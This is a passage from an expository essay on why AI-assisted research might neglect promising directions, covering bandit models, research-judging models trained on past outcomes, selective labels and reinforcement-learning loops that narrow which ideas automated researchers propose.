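Decoys are also common when payoffs follow a curve, but some reduce the payoff only slightly. Suppose the payoff at setting a is 0.7 − (a − 0.7)². The laboratory knows the shape of this curve but not the position or height of its peak, and it can adjust the setting in steps of 0.1. The decoy that Slivkins and colleagues construct has its peak one step from the true one, which would leave the laboratory with a payoff of 0.69 instead of 0.7. A decoy's peak can also be much further away. If the laboratory believes that the peak is at 0.2 with a height of 0.45, it will get exactly 0.45 there and won't detect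 its mistake. So the finding that almost every problem has a decoy doesn't show that almost every problem has one that greatly reduces the payoff.

### Varied contexts

Greedy learners do better if their circumstances vary. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context, which is information about the current situation, such as the type of customer, before it chooses. Slivkins and colleagues show that if payoffs are linear and the contexts are diverse enough, there are no decoys.

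The training method with three design choices shows why. Suppose the laboratory keeps its third choice at −1 but has to run the method in different settings. On small datasets, the first choice has half its usual effect, and on short training runs, the second choice has half its usual effect.

| Setting | Observed payoff | Prediction under the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Small dataset | 0.25 | 0.30 |
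| Short training run | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The decoy's predictions are now wrong. Halving the first effect lowers the payoff by 0.15, so its weight must be 0.3, and halving the second lowers it by 0.1, so its weight must be 0.2. The standard payoff of 0.4 then implies that the third weight is 0.1. The laboratory can conclude that it should switch the third choice to +1, although it has never tried that setting.

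The contexts don't have to vary much. Slivkins and colleagues point out that small changes around a single context are enough if they affect every feature. But learning is slower when the variation is smaller. In earlier work that they cite, each context includes random noise, and the bound on regret is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of that noise.

In research, the varied contexts might be different model sizes, datasets, types of hardware or customer requirements. They help only if they come from outside the laboratory or the laboratory seeks them out. A laboratory that tests every idea on one benchmark, at one scale, has almost no such variation. The automated research loops that He and colleagues studied had nearly as little, since each worked on a single task with a fixed time limit for every attempt. Developers could vary those conditions on purpose, which might be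 cheaper than funding projects in directions they expect to fail.

Trying other directions in varied settings can't reveal a factor that matters only in the neglected one. Slivkins and colleagues give an example in which one option's payoff depends on a feature that no other option has. The learner can measure the weight of every other feature perfectly and still believe that this feature's weight is −1 when it is +1. Suppose direction B depends on whether a new kind of memory works, and no other direction uses that memory. The laboratory could run its other methods in a thousand settings without learning whether the memory works.

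Varied contexts also don't remove decoys when the learner knows only that similar options have similar payoffs. Slivkins and colleagues suggest that greedy learners need both diverse contexts and payoffs that all follow one formula with a few unknown numbers, so that results in one place allow precise conclusions about distant ones. They also cite large-scale experiments in which greedy learning performed well in some settings but explicit exploration was necessary in others.

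### Small variations

Even without such a formula, a laboratory can learn something about nearby options by varying what it already does. In the curve example, a laboratory at a setting of 0.2 believes it is at the peak and expects 0.44 if it moves to 0.3, but it would get 0.54. Enough trials of that step would show the laboratory that the peak is a decoy and which direction to move.

Fudenberg and Levine use the same logic when they doubt that real firms get stuck on the wrong price. They assume that payoffs change smoothly with price, and they point out that inflation constantly changes a firm's real price even if the firm does nothing. Inflation is therefore the kind of outside variation that keeps greedy learners from getting stuck in a contextual bandit.

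The argument also requires enough repetition to separate a small improvement from noise, and subjects in the ultimatum game didn't have enough. It applies more to choices a laboratory can adjust gradually, such as learning rates, than to a move from one research programme to another.

### Partial evidence that points the wrong way

Small variations can do worse than miss a distant improvement. They can produce evidence against it, if the improvement requires several changes at once.

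In Fudenberg and Levine's monopoly example, a foreign investor has two units to place in two countries. Each unit invested under a monopoly is worth 1 to the host country and 2 to the investor, for a total of 3. Under competition it would be worth 3 to the country and 1 to the investor, for a total of 4. An international agency sets policy for both countries and wants to maximise the total, but 10% of the time exactly one government refuses to grant a monopoly and loses its unit to the other country.

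The agency's economists compare countries with and without monopolies:

| Policy in a country | Total welfare in that country |
|---|---|
| No monopoly, while the other country has one | 0 |
| Monopoly (3 in 90% of cases and 6 in 10%) | 3.3 |
| No monopoly in either country (never observed) | 4 |

Counting each country separately gives about 3.2 instead of 3.3, which doesn't affect the argument. The agency concludes that monopolies are much better. It has experimental evidence about the alternative, and more evidence of the same kind would only make it more confident. The investor leaves a country without a monopoly because the other country offers a better deal, which it would not find there if both countries changed policy. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that a self-confirming equilibrium may survive small discoveries even if discovering the whole truth would end it.

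Something similar can happen when a laboratory tests one change at a time. Suppose a new optimiser works well only with larger batches of training data, and larger batches work well only with the new optimiser:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Current method | 50% |
| New optimiser only | 30% |
| Larger batches only | 40% |
| Both changes | 70% |

A laboratory that tests the changes separately finds that one lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points and the other by 10. If it assumes that these effects add up, it will predict a success rate of 20% for the combination. Testing each change more carefully will make the laboratory more confident in this prediction, which is 50 points too low. The linear formula that made varied contexts so informative causes the error here, because the true payoffs don't follow it.

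The laboratory could still discover the combination by accident, but that might take a long time. Fudenberg and Levine note that if each government independently had a 10% chance of refusing to grant a monopoly, both would refuse only 1% of the time. Likewise, if a laboratory tries each change at random in 10% of its projects, about 10 projects in 1,000 will include both. The laboratory should expect about seven of those ten to succeed, compared with five under the current method, a difference too small to notice. If the improvement needed three changes, only about one project in 1,000 would include them all.

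Local evidence is therefore most reliable when the effect of one change doesn't depend on the others. An AI researcher that makes many small changes and keeps the ones that help would do well in such cases. But even with accurate measurements, it would tend to reject each part of a combination like this one, because the parts don't help on their own.

### How far AI can reach from known results

An AI system trained on a large body of research might judge untried directions better than a laboratory using its own results. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models an AI that is excellent at filling gaps between known results but can't go beyond them.

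In the model, questions lie along a line, and scientists have answered some of them. The answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path on which nearby points tend to have similar values. Between two known answers a distance X apart, the variance around the best guess at distance d from one of them is d(X − d)/X. At distance d beyond the last known answer, the variance is d, so it grows with distance.

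Guesses therefore remain useful further from the nearest known result when they concern questions between two results than when they concern questions beyond the last one. If a decision-maker can tolerate a variance of q, the best guesses are good enough everywhere in a gap of length 4q, including at the midpoint, which is 2q from the nearest result. Beyond the last result, they are good enough only up to a distance of q.

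Gans then adds an AI tool that correctly answers any question between two known results if they are no further apart than the tool's range, but gives no reliable answers elsewhere. For example, if researchers know a drug's effects at 10 mg and 50 mg, the tool can predict its effects at 30 mg but not at 100 mg. He also cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, which he describes as interpolating between known structures. The sharp limit is a simplifying assumption, and he argues that a more gradual one wouldn't change his main conclusions.

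We can extend this model to success rates, although Gans doesn't apply it that way. Suppose direction B lies halfway between A, which succeeds 50% of the time, and C, which succeeds 30% of the time. The best guess for B without the AI tool is 40%, as in the decoy. More generally, the best guess for any point in a gap lies between the values at the two ends, and the best guess beyond the last known point is the value at that point. An untried direction therefore never looks better than the best known one, so a greedy learner would have no reason to try one, even with perfectly calibrated beliefs. If A and C are within the AI tool's range, however, the tool will correctly estimate B's success rate at 70%, and the neglect will end without anyone trying B.

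An AI tool with a longer range doesn't always encourage scientists to explore further. In the model, scientists choose how far beyond the last known result to work, and they get credit for improving other people's decisions. When research costs are close to zero, a scientist without AI would choose a distance of about 3q, which has a value of 1.5q. With a tool whose range is 2q, the scientist can choose a distance of 2q and let the tool answer every question in between, for a value of 2q. The scientist's work is therefore less novel than it would be without the tool. Scientists ignore the tool if its range is below 1.5q, and if its range is above 3q, they go further than they would without it.

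Once scientists adapt to the tool, they advance in equal steps that match its range, and AI-assisted knowledge eventually covers any given point on the line. This encouraging result depends on the model's assumption that scientists get credit for making more questions answerable, whether or not the answers are favorable. As noted earlier, an outcome-trained AI researcher may get no such credit.

A distant result can also be worth more than it seems. Suppose a scientist makes a discovery at 1.8 times the tool's range from the nearest known result. The tool can't fill the gap, but one further discovery at the midpoint would let the tool answer every question in it. A laboratory that judged the distant project only by its immediate benefits would undervalue it. Gans thinks that capable AI strengthens the case for funding very novel research, partly because scientists might otherwise concentrate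 on the questions that decision-makers already ask.

In practice, a laboratory may not know which untried directions an AI system can handle. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) considers a system whose knowledge covers randomly scattered points, so it can be excellent on one task and confidently wrong on a very similar-looking one. Users care about its reliability on their own task but usually see only coarse measures of its overall quality. A research judge could likewise have a good average record and still be badly wrong about B. Only tests on unfamiliar work can show how far a trained judge's knowledge extends.

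## What research-judging models learn from and how they rate untried work

In one small comparison, a model trained on past results to judge research predicted the outcomes of new experiments better than human experts did. It is much less clear whether such models can rate a direction nobody has worked on, because nearly all their training labels come from work that somebody chose to do.

People who expect neglect to last think a research-judging model trained on past outcomes will overlook the same directions the field does. Those who expect researchers to correct themselves think good judgment carries over to new work, so such a model could recommend a neglected direction before anyone has tried it.

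### What the judges learn from

The three judges below each compare two ideas at a time. Each pair is presented in both orders, and a judge gets credit only if it picks the right idea both times. A judge that picked at random each time would score 25%, and one that picked an idea at random and kept it in both orders would score 50%.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took their labels from the results tables of conference papers. Each example describes a goal and two methods tested in the same paper, and the label records which method won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and added a tool that finds and summarises earlier papers. Every pair in the test set included at least one method published after the model's training data ended.

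In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of methods from public language-task leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark. They trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to predict which method in each pair scored higher.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model on citation counts. They made about 720,000 pairs of papers from arXiv, a public research archive, with both papers in each pair from the same field and period. The model reads the two titles and abstracts and predicts which paper has more citations.

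| Judge | Before training | After training | On less familiar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues (experimental results) | about 52% | 77.0% | 63.6% on unpublished ideas |
| Mule and colleagues (leaderboards) | 20.1% | 77.1% | 45.7% on benchmarks outside language tasks |
| Tong and colleagues (citations) | 69.7% | 82.7% | 70.9% on physics papers, after training only on computer science |

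The test on unpublished ideas comes closest to rating untried work. An earlier study collected 35 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, about half from an AI system and the rest from human experts. Researchers carried them out, which took an average of 103 hours per idea. Wen and colleagues compared each idea with an existing method and had 33 pairs left after removing ties.

Their system got 21 of the 33 right. Coin flips would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. If most of the new ideas failed, a judge could also have beaten 50% by always preferring the existing method. The ideas were new, but they concerned prompting, a direction on which researchers had already published a great deal.

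The leaderboard judge did worse on tasks further from its training data. Mule and colleagues tried several training methods, and the best reached only 49.1% on benchmarks outside language tasks, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. That is better than guessing afresh each time but no better than guessing once and sticking to it. The best-scoring version also tended to give superficial reasons, such as that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Preferring newer ideas may work for leaderboards, but it would make it harder to find an old direction that people dropped too early.

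A fourth system learns to write proposals instead of comparing them. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2024 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. To score a proposal, a program finds the ten most similar papers from 2025, a language model rates how well the proposal matches each one, and the highest rating becomes the score. Training raised the average score of their largest model from 63.0 to 69.7.

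Under this score, a proposal does well if other researchers soon do something similar. A proposal for a direction that everyone continues to neglect will score badly, however good it is, because nothing will match it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score rewards "mainstream or incremental research directions" and can be unfair to original work. They also had experts compare 60 of the model's proposals with proposals derived from published papers. The experts preferred the model's proposal 25 times and the paper-derived one 25 times, with ten ties, so the model's proposals at least look sensible to experts.

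### The case that research taste is learnable

Human researchers are a weak baseline for this task. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers to predict the results of 45 pairs in language research, with five people judging each pair in a topic they knew. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time and the system 64.4%. The best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, reached only 60.0%. The system beat the majority vote by only seven pairs, but the result gives no reason to think that experts are better at this task.

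The judges also seem to learn something fairly general. Tong and colleagues' judge was right on 83.1% of pairs from 2025, after its training period, so it was as accurate as it was on older papers. Although it was trained only on citations, it also picked the paper with better peer-review scores 88.5% of the time and the paper with more online attention 86.3% of the time. It still outperformed the untrained model when both papers in a pair were linked to the same researcher, so it wasn't simply recognising famous authors or institutions. Accuracy rose steadily with more data and larger models.

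Wen and colleagues also looked for shortcuts. Their judge did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea did not mislead it. They then tested 289 other possible shortcuts suggested by a language model. For 255 of these, accuracy stayed above 62% on the pairs where the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. In one of the exceptions, which is relevant to neglect, the judge was right 81% of the time when the winning idea was the more specialised one, but only 62% when it was the more general one.

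A judge could also plausibly rate new ideas because most of them combine familiar parts. Wen and colleagues' system breaks a new idea into components and searches for earlier results on each, much as the laboratory worked out B's success rate from a training stage that A and B shared. If most neglected directions are unusual combinations of parts that researchers understand, a judge might rate them accurately without any results from the directions themselves.

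A judge can then help generate ideas. Tong and colleagues used theirs to train a second model that proposes follow-ups to a given paper. The model writes several proposals, the judge compares every pair, and training favours those that win most often. Three other language models rated the trained model's proposals above the original model's 81.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% when the researchers used an untrained judge instead. Nobody has tested the proposals experimentally. The starting papers were highly cited, so the model was trained to extend work that was already popular.

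Defenders of these models can fairly add that human researchers learn from the same published record, so people will also find it hard to judge a good direction that the record leaves out. A model only needs to judge directions better than the people who would otherwise choose them.

### Outcomes exist only for work someone chose to do

A court can see whether the defendants it releases before trial return, but not whether those it jailed would have returned. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision process the system is supposed to improve.

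Courts can partly overcome this problem because some judges are more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would jail, and the lenient judge's records show what happens to them. Similarly, if one laboratory funds a direction that others avoid, its results can correct everyone's estimates. But if every laboratory avoids the direction, there are no results to correct them with.

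The way developers build training pairs adds another gap. Wen and colleagues compare only methods from the same paper, because results from different papers may not be comparable. Mule and colleagues compare methods on the same leaderboard, and Tong and colleagues compare papers from the same field and period. These precautions are sensible because without them, for example, the citation judge might learn only that large fields produce more citations.

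But they also mean that none of the judges is trained on comparisons between fields, or between a popular approach and one that has no benchmark. A laboratory has to make those comparisons when it decides how much to invest in each research programme. A judge could be excellent at choosing between two projects within one research direction and still have learned little about whether the laboratory should leave that direction.

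### Two judges with the same score

Suppose two judges are each right 77% of the time when comparing ideas from directions that researchers have already tried. Projects in direction A succeed half the time. Nobody has tried direction B, where 70% of projects would succeed. Judge 1 correctly puts B's success rate at 70%, while Judge 2 puts it at 40%.

When the laboratory compares an idea from A with one from B, Judge 1 always chooses the idea from B and Judge 2 always chooses the idea from A. In half of these comparisons, both ideas would work or both would fail, so the choice makes no difference. In the other half, only one idea would work, and 70% of the time it is the one from B.

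| Comparisons | Judge 1 is right | Judge 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Published test set, with no ideas from B | 77% | 77% |
| A against B, where only one idea would work | 70% | 30% |
| Equal mix of the two kinds | 73.5% | 53.5% |

The published test can't distinguish the judges, but a laboratory that follows Judge 1 will get 70 successes from 100 projects in B, while one that follows Judge 2 will stay with A and get 50.

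A few results from B would barely help developers tell the two judges apart. If ten of the 1,585 pairs in a test set the size of Wen and colleagues' compared A with B, Judge 1 would get about seven right and Judge 2 about three. Their overall scores would differ by a quarter of a percentage point, but each score has a margin of error of about two points. Developers would have to report accuracy on those pairs separately to see the difference, and ten pairs is a small sample.

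Retraining Judge 2 on the laboratory's own results won't help either, because a laboratory that follows Judge 2 gets no results from B.

### Slow and hard-to-score directions

Some directions are much less likely than others to produce labels, even when a few people work on them. Wen and colleagues used a language model to filter out papers that were not empirical, such as those about "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic. They also dropped pairs with results on fewer than three benchmarks. Mule and colleagues could include only methods that appeared on a leaderboard. These rules make the labels more reliable, but they remove whole kinds of research from the training data.

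Conceptual alignment research is likely to be neglected. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Conceptual work in this field addresses questions such as what it would mean for a system to be honest, or whether a safety argument would still hold for a much more capable system. A good answer might change what other researchers build several years later, but it doesn't raise any benchmark scores at the time.

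Citations do cover conceptual papers, but they can take years to reflect a paper's importance. Suppose one paper gets 20 citations in its first year, and its yearly count halves every year after that. Another gets two in its first year, four in the second, six in the third and so on. The second paper doesn't overtake the first in total citations until the sixth year, so a judge trained on the first five years of citations would wrongly learn to prefer the first. Tong and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest modelling how citations change over time. Their test on 2025 papers can't show whether the judge recognises papers that succeed slowly, since none of those papers had been out for even two years.

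A direction can also look worse than it is if its failures become clear sooner than its successes. Suppose a laboratory starts 100 projects in B every year, of which 30 fail within a year and 70 succeed after five years. After four years, the laboratory has recorded 120 failures and no successes. After six years, it has recorded 180 failures and 140 successes, an apparent success rate of 44%. A judge trained on those records would rank B below A, although B's true rate is 70%. The laboratory would discover the mistake if it let the unfinished projects run, but not if it cancelled them because the judge rated them poorly.

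Developers could ask experts for labels instead of waiting for outcomes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected such labels for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and the estimated agreement among human researchers is 77%. Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

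This method can label work that nobody has done, which outcome data can't. However, the benchmark covers only empirical safety proposals, so conceptual work is missing here too. Baig and colleagues also kept only the labels that researchers reported strong confidence in. That makes the benchmark more consistent, but it probably removes many of the unfamiliar proposals that experts are unsure about. And if most experts underrate B, a judge trained on their opinions will learn to underrate it too.

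Peer reviewers can label work before anyone knows its long-term impact. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. Using these scores shortens the wait for labels, but someone must still do the research and submit it first.

### What models prefer when no outcome exists

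Language models have preferences about untried work even if nobody has trained them as judges. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research project's goal and main results and asked which of two directions the project should pursue next. The project's authors had recommended one direction. The other came from a similar paper and had been checked to be a plausible next step.

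One project trained AI agents to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers. The researchers recommended giving the agents tools that scientists use, such as the ability to follow citations. The alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

The test had 80 pairs from 19 machine-learning papers. Eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Qwen, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, saw each pair in both orders:

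- they chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, depending on the model;
- they chose the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%, which Trehan and Chopra call "stable divergence";
- they changed their answer with the order in 12.5% to 28.7%.

Different models often had the same stable divergences. At least four of the eight models preferred the alternative in 24 of the 80 pairs. If the models had diverged independently at their average rate of 26%, we would expect about 11 such pairs. Across four variations of the prompt, models kept between 67% and 81% of their stable divergences on average. Most of the rest became inconsistent answers instead of switches to the authors' direction.

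Similarity to the existing project explains little of the disagreement. The authors' direction was closer to the project in 80% of all pairs and in 77% of the stable divergences, so the models were not just choosing the direction that looked most familiar. This is mildly reassuring, because models with that preference would tend to neglect new directions.

The models seemed to choose some kinds of work more than others. In 55 of the 169 stable divergences, the authors had recommended better data or infrastructure and the model chose a new method. In another 35, the authors had recommended a new method or a practical application and the model chose scaling up or testing how widely a result applies. Trehan and Chopra warn that these counts don't account for how often each option was available, and some models also switched from new methods to infrastructure.

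None of this shows that the models were wrong, because the authors' recommendation isn't necessarily the better direction. Trehan and Chopra don't treat it as the correct answer, and in a small pilot, ten people chose it in only 61% of 95 responses. The models may have agreed partly because some of the alternatives were better ideas.

But the results suggest a laboratory that lets a language model choose research directions starts with preferences no experiment has tested. Apart from any effect on variety across laboratories, those preferences would determine which directions produce results for the next judge to learn from.

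One possible correction is to train judges on the tastes of individual researchers, including those who disagree with their field. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried this with seven researchers in quantum algorithms. They started with a general judge and adjusted it to each person using 15 comparisons. The researchers often disagreed, and two made opposite choices on the same pairs.

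Personal adjustment raised the general judge's score only slightly, from 0.680 to 0.693. Fan and colleagues scored the judges on ten new comparisons per researcher, giving more weight to choices the researcher felt sure about. When they used the same personal feedback to adjust other general judges, the scores ranged from 0.583 to 0.667. The starting judge therefore mattered more than the 15 comparisons used as feedback, and a researcher who believed in B would probably need to give much more feedback to overcome a general judge that rated B poorly. Disagreement among researchers still helps because it makes it more likely that someone will try B.

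### Testing a judge on old data

A direct test would go back to a time when people were neglecting a direction that later succeeded:

1. Choose a past date and train the judge only on information available by then.
2. List directions that few people were pursuing at that date, including some that later succeeded and some that people later tried without success.
3. Ask the judge to compare them with the popular directions of the time.
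4. Check whether it rated the later successes above the later failures, and above the popular directions they eventually outperformed.

For example, a judge with data up to 2005 could compare neural networks with the methods most machine-learning researchers then preferred. The failures in the second step matter because a judge that liked every unpopular direction would otherwise get a perfect score.

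No published study seems to have run this exact test, but several have used parts of it. *Proof of Time* (2026) describes the basic principle of freezing the evidence at one date, asking a model to predict later signals, and scoring the predictions once those signals are available. The signals include awards and influence, which the benchmark treats as imperfect proxies for an idea's quality. *ForeSci* (2026) gives AI systems only the literature up to a cutoff date, and some of its tasks have them forecast research directions or rank directions for a research plan.

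The closest study may be *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), which tests whether a system for detecting promising topics would have found them early. It compares the system's list from a past date with topics drawn at random from the same candidates, and counts how many on each list later met a preset threshold to become "champions". Across five yearly lists (2017 to 2021), the system found 3.1 times as many champions as random selection did. With the longest follow-up, four years, the ratio fell to 2.5 because more of the random topics had met the threshold.

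This is good evidence that early signs of success exist and that a system can use them. But a topic that is about to grow may already be attracting attention, while a neglected direction may show no such signs. The lower ratio at four years also fits the concern that short tests miss slow successes, although the drop is modest.

Scoring such tests by what researchers later published creates another difficulty. *HindSight* (2026) compared 200 AI-generated ideas with later papers and found that the ideas a language model rated as more novel tended to score worse. It interprets this as a sign that language models reward ideas for sounding novel. But it also acknowledges that its score favours ideas close to published work, and that bias would penalise ideas that really were novel. We can't tell from the correlation how much each explanation contributes.

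*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) could be a starting point for a better test. It assembled 400 proposals, each with at least one contribution that was absent from the earlier papers it searched but present in later ones. The study used them only to test whether AI systems can recognise new ideas. A test of whether they can recognise good ones would also need proposals that researchers later tried and found to be worse.

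Keeping later knowledge out of the judge would be hard. A language model trained on recent text has already learned that neural networks succeeded, so fine-tuning it on papers from before 2005 would not make the test fair. Developers could use models whose training data ended a few years ago, but few directions go from neglect to clear success that quickly. With only ten suitable directions, a judge guessing at random between success and failure would still get seven or more right 17% of the time.

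Even a perfect version of the test would have its own selective labels problem, because we can find out whether a neglected direction was good only if someone eventually tries it. Suppose that 40 directions were neglected at the chosen date and 12 of them were better than current practice. Researchers later tried ten of the 40, and six turned out to be better. A judge that identified five of those six would look excellent, even if it missed the six good directions nobody tried and so found only five of the 12. It might well miss them, since researchers probably went back to the directions that showed some visible promise.

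A laboratory could learn about the rest by running a random sample of the ideas its judge rates poorly. The results would not depend on anyone's opinion of which ideas deserved a trial. Each idea took 103 hours in the study that Wen and colleagues used. At that rate, 50 ideas would take about 5,200 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work, although AI agents could presumably do much of it more cheaply. Even so, 103-hour projects would reveal little about directions that take years to produce useful results.

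## Whether AI research agents try enough alternatives

An AI system can neglect a research direction even if no judge steers it away. People who expect the neglect to last think training on results makes a system propose fewer and fewer kinds of work. Those who expect the system to correct itself reply that it still samples its proposals at random, so it will eventually try the better direction. The delay depends mostly on how often the system proposes that direction now.

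### How training on results can starve a direction

A simple model of an outcome-trained AI researcher gives each direction a score θ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π_a = exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

After each project, training adjusts the scores. Under the standard method, called policy gradient, the expected change in direction a's score is

E[Δθ_a] = η · π_a · (r_a − r̄)

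Here η is the step size, r_a is the direction's average payoff, and r̄ is the average payoff of everything the system currently proposes. The probability π_a appears because the system learns about a direction mainly by trying it. If the system rarely proposes a direction, that direction's score hardly changes, however good the direction is.

The table applies this to the earlier example, where A succeeds 50% of the time and B 70%, with a step size of 0.1. The last column follows the average trend and leaves out random variation.

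| B's share of proposals now | Expected change in B's score per project | Projects until B makes up half of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0018 | 330 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 2,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.00002 | 25,000 |

Each time B becomes ten times rarer, the system needs roughly ten times as many projects to recover. A laboratory that tested B on purpose would need only about 47 trials.

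Developers often score a batch of proposals together and reward each one for beating the batch's average. This doesn't help if B is missing from the batch. When B makes up 0.1% of proposals, 77% of batches of 256 don't include it.

In a real language model, training on A can also change how often the model proposes B, so the table is only a rough guide to how slow the recovery could be.

### Why the best option may win too late

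However, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that the stochastic gradient method converges to the best option in a bandit problem, even with a constant step size. The probability of choosing an option can't fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the learner tries every option infinitely often. A 2024 sequel, *Small steps no more*, extends the result to any constant step size.

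In this simple setting, then, starvation is not a self-confirming equilibrium. Unlike a greedy learner, a softmax learner always returns to B eventually.

The learner may still return to B too late for it to matter. If B's probability fell as 1/t, the learner would try B only about seven times between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. In one of the experiments described below, each project takes up to 25 minutes on eight graphics processors, so 25,000 projects could use about 83,000 processor-hours. Developers will usually end the training run, replace the model or change the task long before a learner completes that many.

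Developers can slow the starvation by penalising the model for moving away from its starting probabilities, but this penalty also holds back directions that were rare to begin with. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from those probabilities, the best policy multiplies each direction's starting probability by exp(r_a/β), where r_a is the direction's reward, and rescales. With β = 0.05, direction B makes up 86% of proposals after training has fully converged if it started at 10%, but only 5% if it started at 0.1%.

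### Search and training on executed ideas

The most direct evidence comes from Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They built a system that tests research ideas automatically and compared two ways for language models to learn from the results.

Their executor takes an idea written in ordinary language. A language model writes ten versions of the changes the idea requires in a baseline program, and can revise a version up to twice if it doesn't fit. The executor takes the first version that fits, runs the experiment on graphics processors and returns a score.

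Si and colleagues used two tasks. In the post-training task, the model proposes better ways to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems in a fixed time. In the pretraining task, it proposes faster ways to train a 124-million-parameter language model. Each pretraining idea ran for 25 minutes, and its reward was 1 divided by the final loss (a measure of prediction error). They then measured how long training with the best idea took to reach a target loss.

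The first learning method was evolutionary search, which leaves the proposing model unchanged but shows it earlier ideas and their results. In each round, part of the batch had to vary or combine ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the rest had to differ from earlier ideas. The split began at half and half and then shifted towards variations. Within ten rounds, the search had clearly beaten both baselines:

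| | Post-training (accuracy) | Pretraining (time to target) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human solution | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human accuracy is the best result from a Stanford graduate class, and the human time is the record on a public leaderboard as of December 2025. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas also work on other datasets or larger models.

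The search also outperformed sampling the same number of ideas and keeping the best, so the model did learn from earlier results. But only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving with more rounds. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found that a simpler training objective beat the standard one on the post-training task, used that finding in every later round, and reached its best score in round two. GPT-5 also levelled off early. These three models date from 2025, so newer ones might do better.

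The pretraining result is good evidence that the search missed better options, because people had already found methods about nine times as fast as the best one it found. We can't tell from the scores whether the models never generated those ideas, dropped them after a bad result, or failed to write working code for them.

The second method was reinforcement learning, which changes the model that proposes the ideas. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on batches of 256 ideas for the post-training task and 128 for pretraining. The average accuracy of its post-training ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, and its average pretraining reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best idea in each batch did not improve on either task.

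The model learned to propose mostly two simple changes: replacing one normalisation method with another, and averaging weights over recent training steps. These made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start of the pretraining run and 119 of 128 by the end. Weight averaging is a good idea, and the search's best pretraining recipe combines it with many other changes. But a model that mostly proposes these two changes is unlikely to find such a combination.

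This looks much like the starvation in the softmax example, although the evidence for the cause is indirect. Si and colleagues also tried three remedies on the post-training task:

- They showed the model examples from the previous round, which made no clear difference.
- They rewarded longer output. The model's reasoning stopped getting shorter, but its total reward did not rise.
- They penalised ideas that resembled those from the previous round. The ideas stayed varied, but their scores were not clearly better than without the penalty.

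They stopped these runs early, so the remedies might have helped later. Still, the third result suggests that more variety doesn't automatically produce better ideas. In the code-improvement loops that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, wider search made a much larger share of the gain real.

### A poor idea or a poor executor

When an idea failed to run, Si and colleagues gave it a reward of zero. This is a natural choice, but the model then received the same score for a bad idea as for a good idea with a bug in the code.

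The share of ideas that ran depended heavily on which model implemented them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 84% of its own post-training ideas to run, while GPT-5 got only 42% of the same ideas to run. For pretraining, the figures were 90% and 78%. Most failures involved complicated changes, such as training a second network to predict future rewards, or software packages that the system didn't support.

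In the pretraining task, the size of the rewards made this problem worse. An idea that only matched the baseline's loss of 3.255 earned 0.307. The best idea that any model found had a loss of 3.141 and would earn 0.318, only 0.011 more, while a crash lost about 0.3. If that idea crashed more than 3.5% of the time, it would earn less on average than a trivial change that always ran. (This arithmetic is not in the paper.) Crashes mattered less in the post-training task, where an idea that reached 69.4% accuracy could crash up to 31% of the time and still match the baseline on average.

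So the model may have mainly learned to propose code that runs. If every pretraining idea that ran had exactly matched the baseline, an increase from 63% to 80% in the share of ideas that ran would account for the whole rise in average reward. Si and colleagues found signs of this in the model's reasoning. Early in training, ideas that followed long reasoning ran less often than those that followed short reasoning, and the reasoning then became much shorter. They suggest that longer reasoning goes with more complex ideas, which fail more often.

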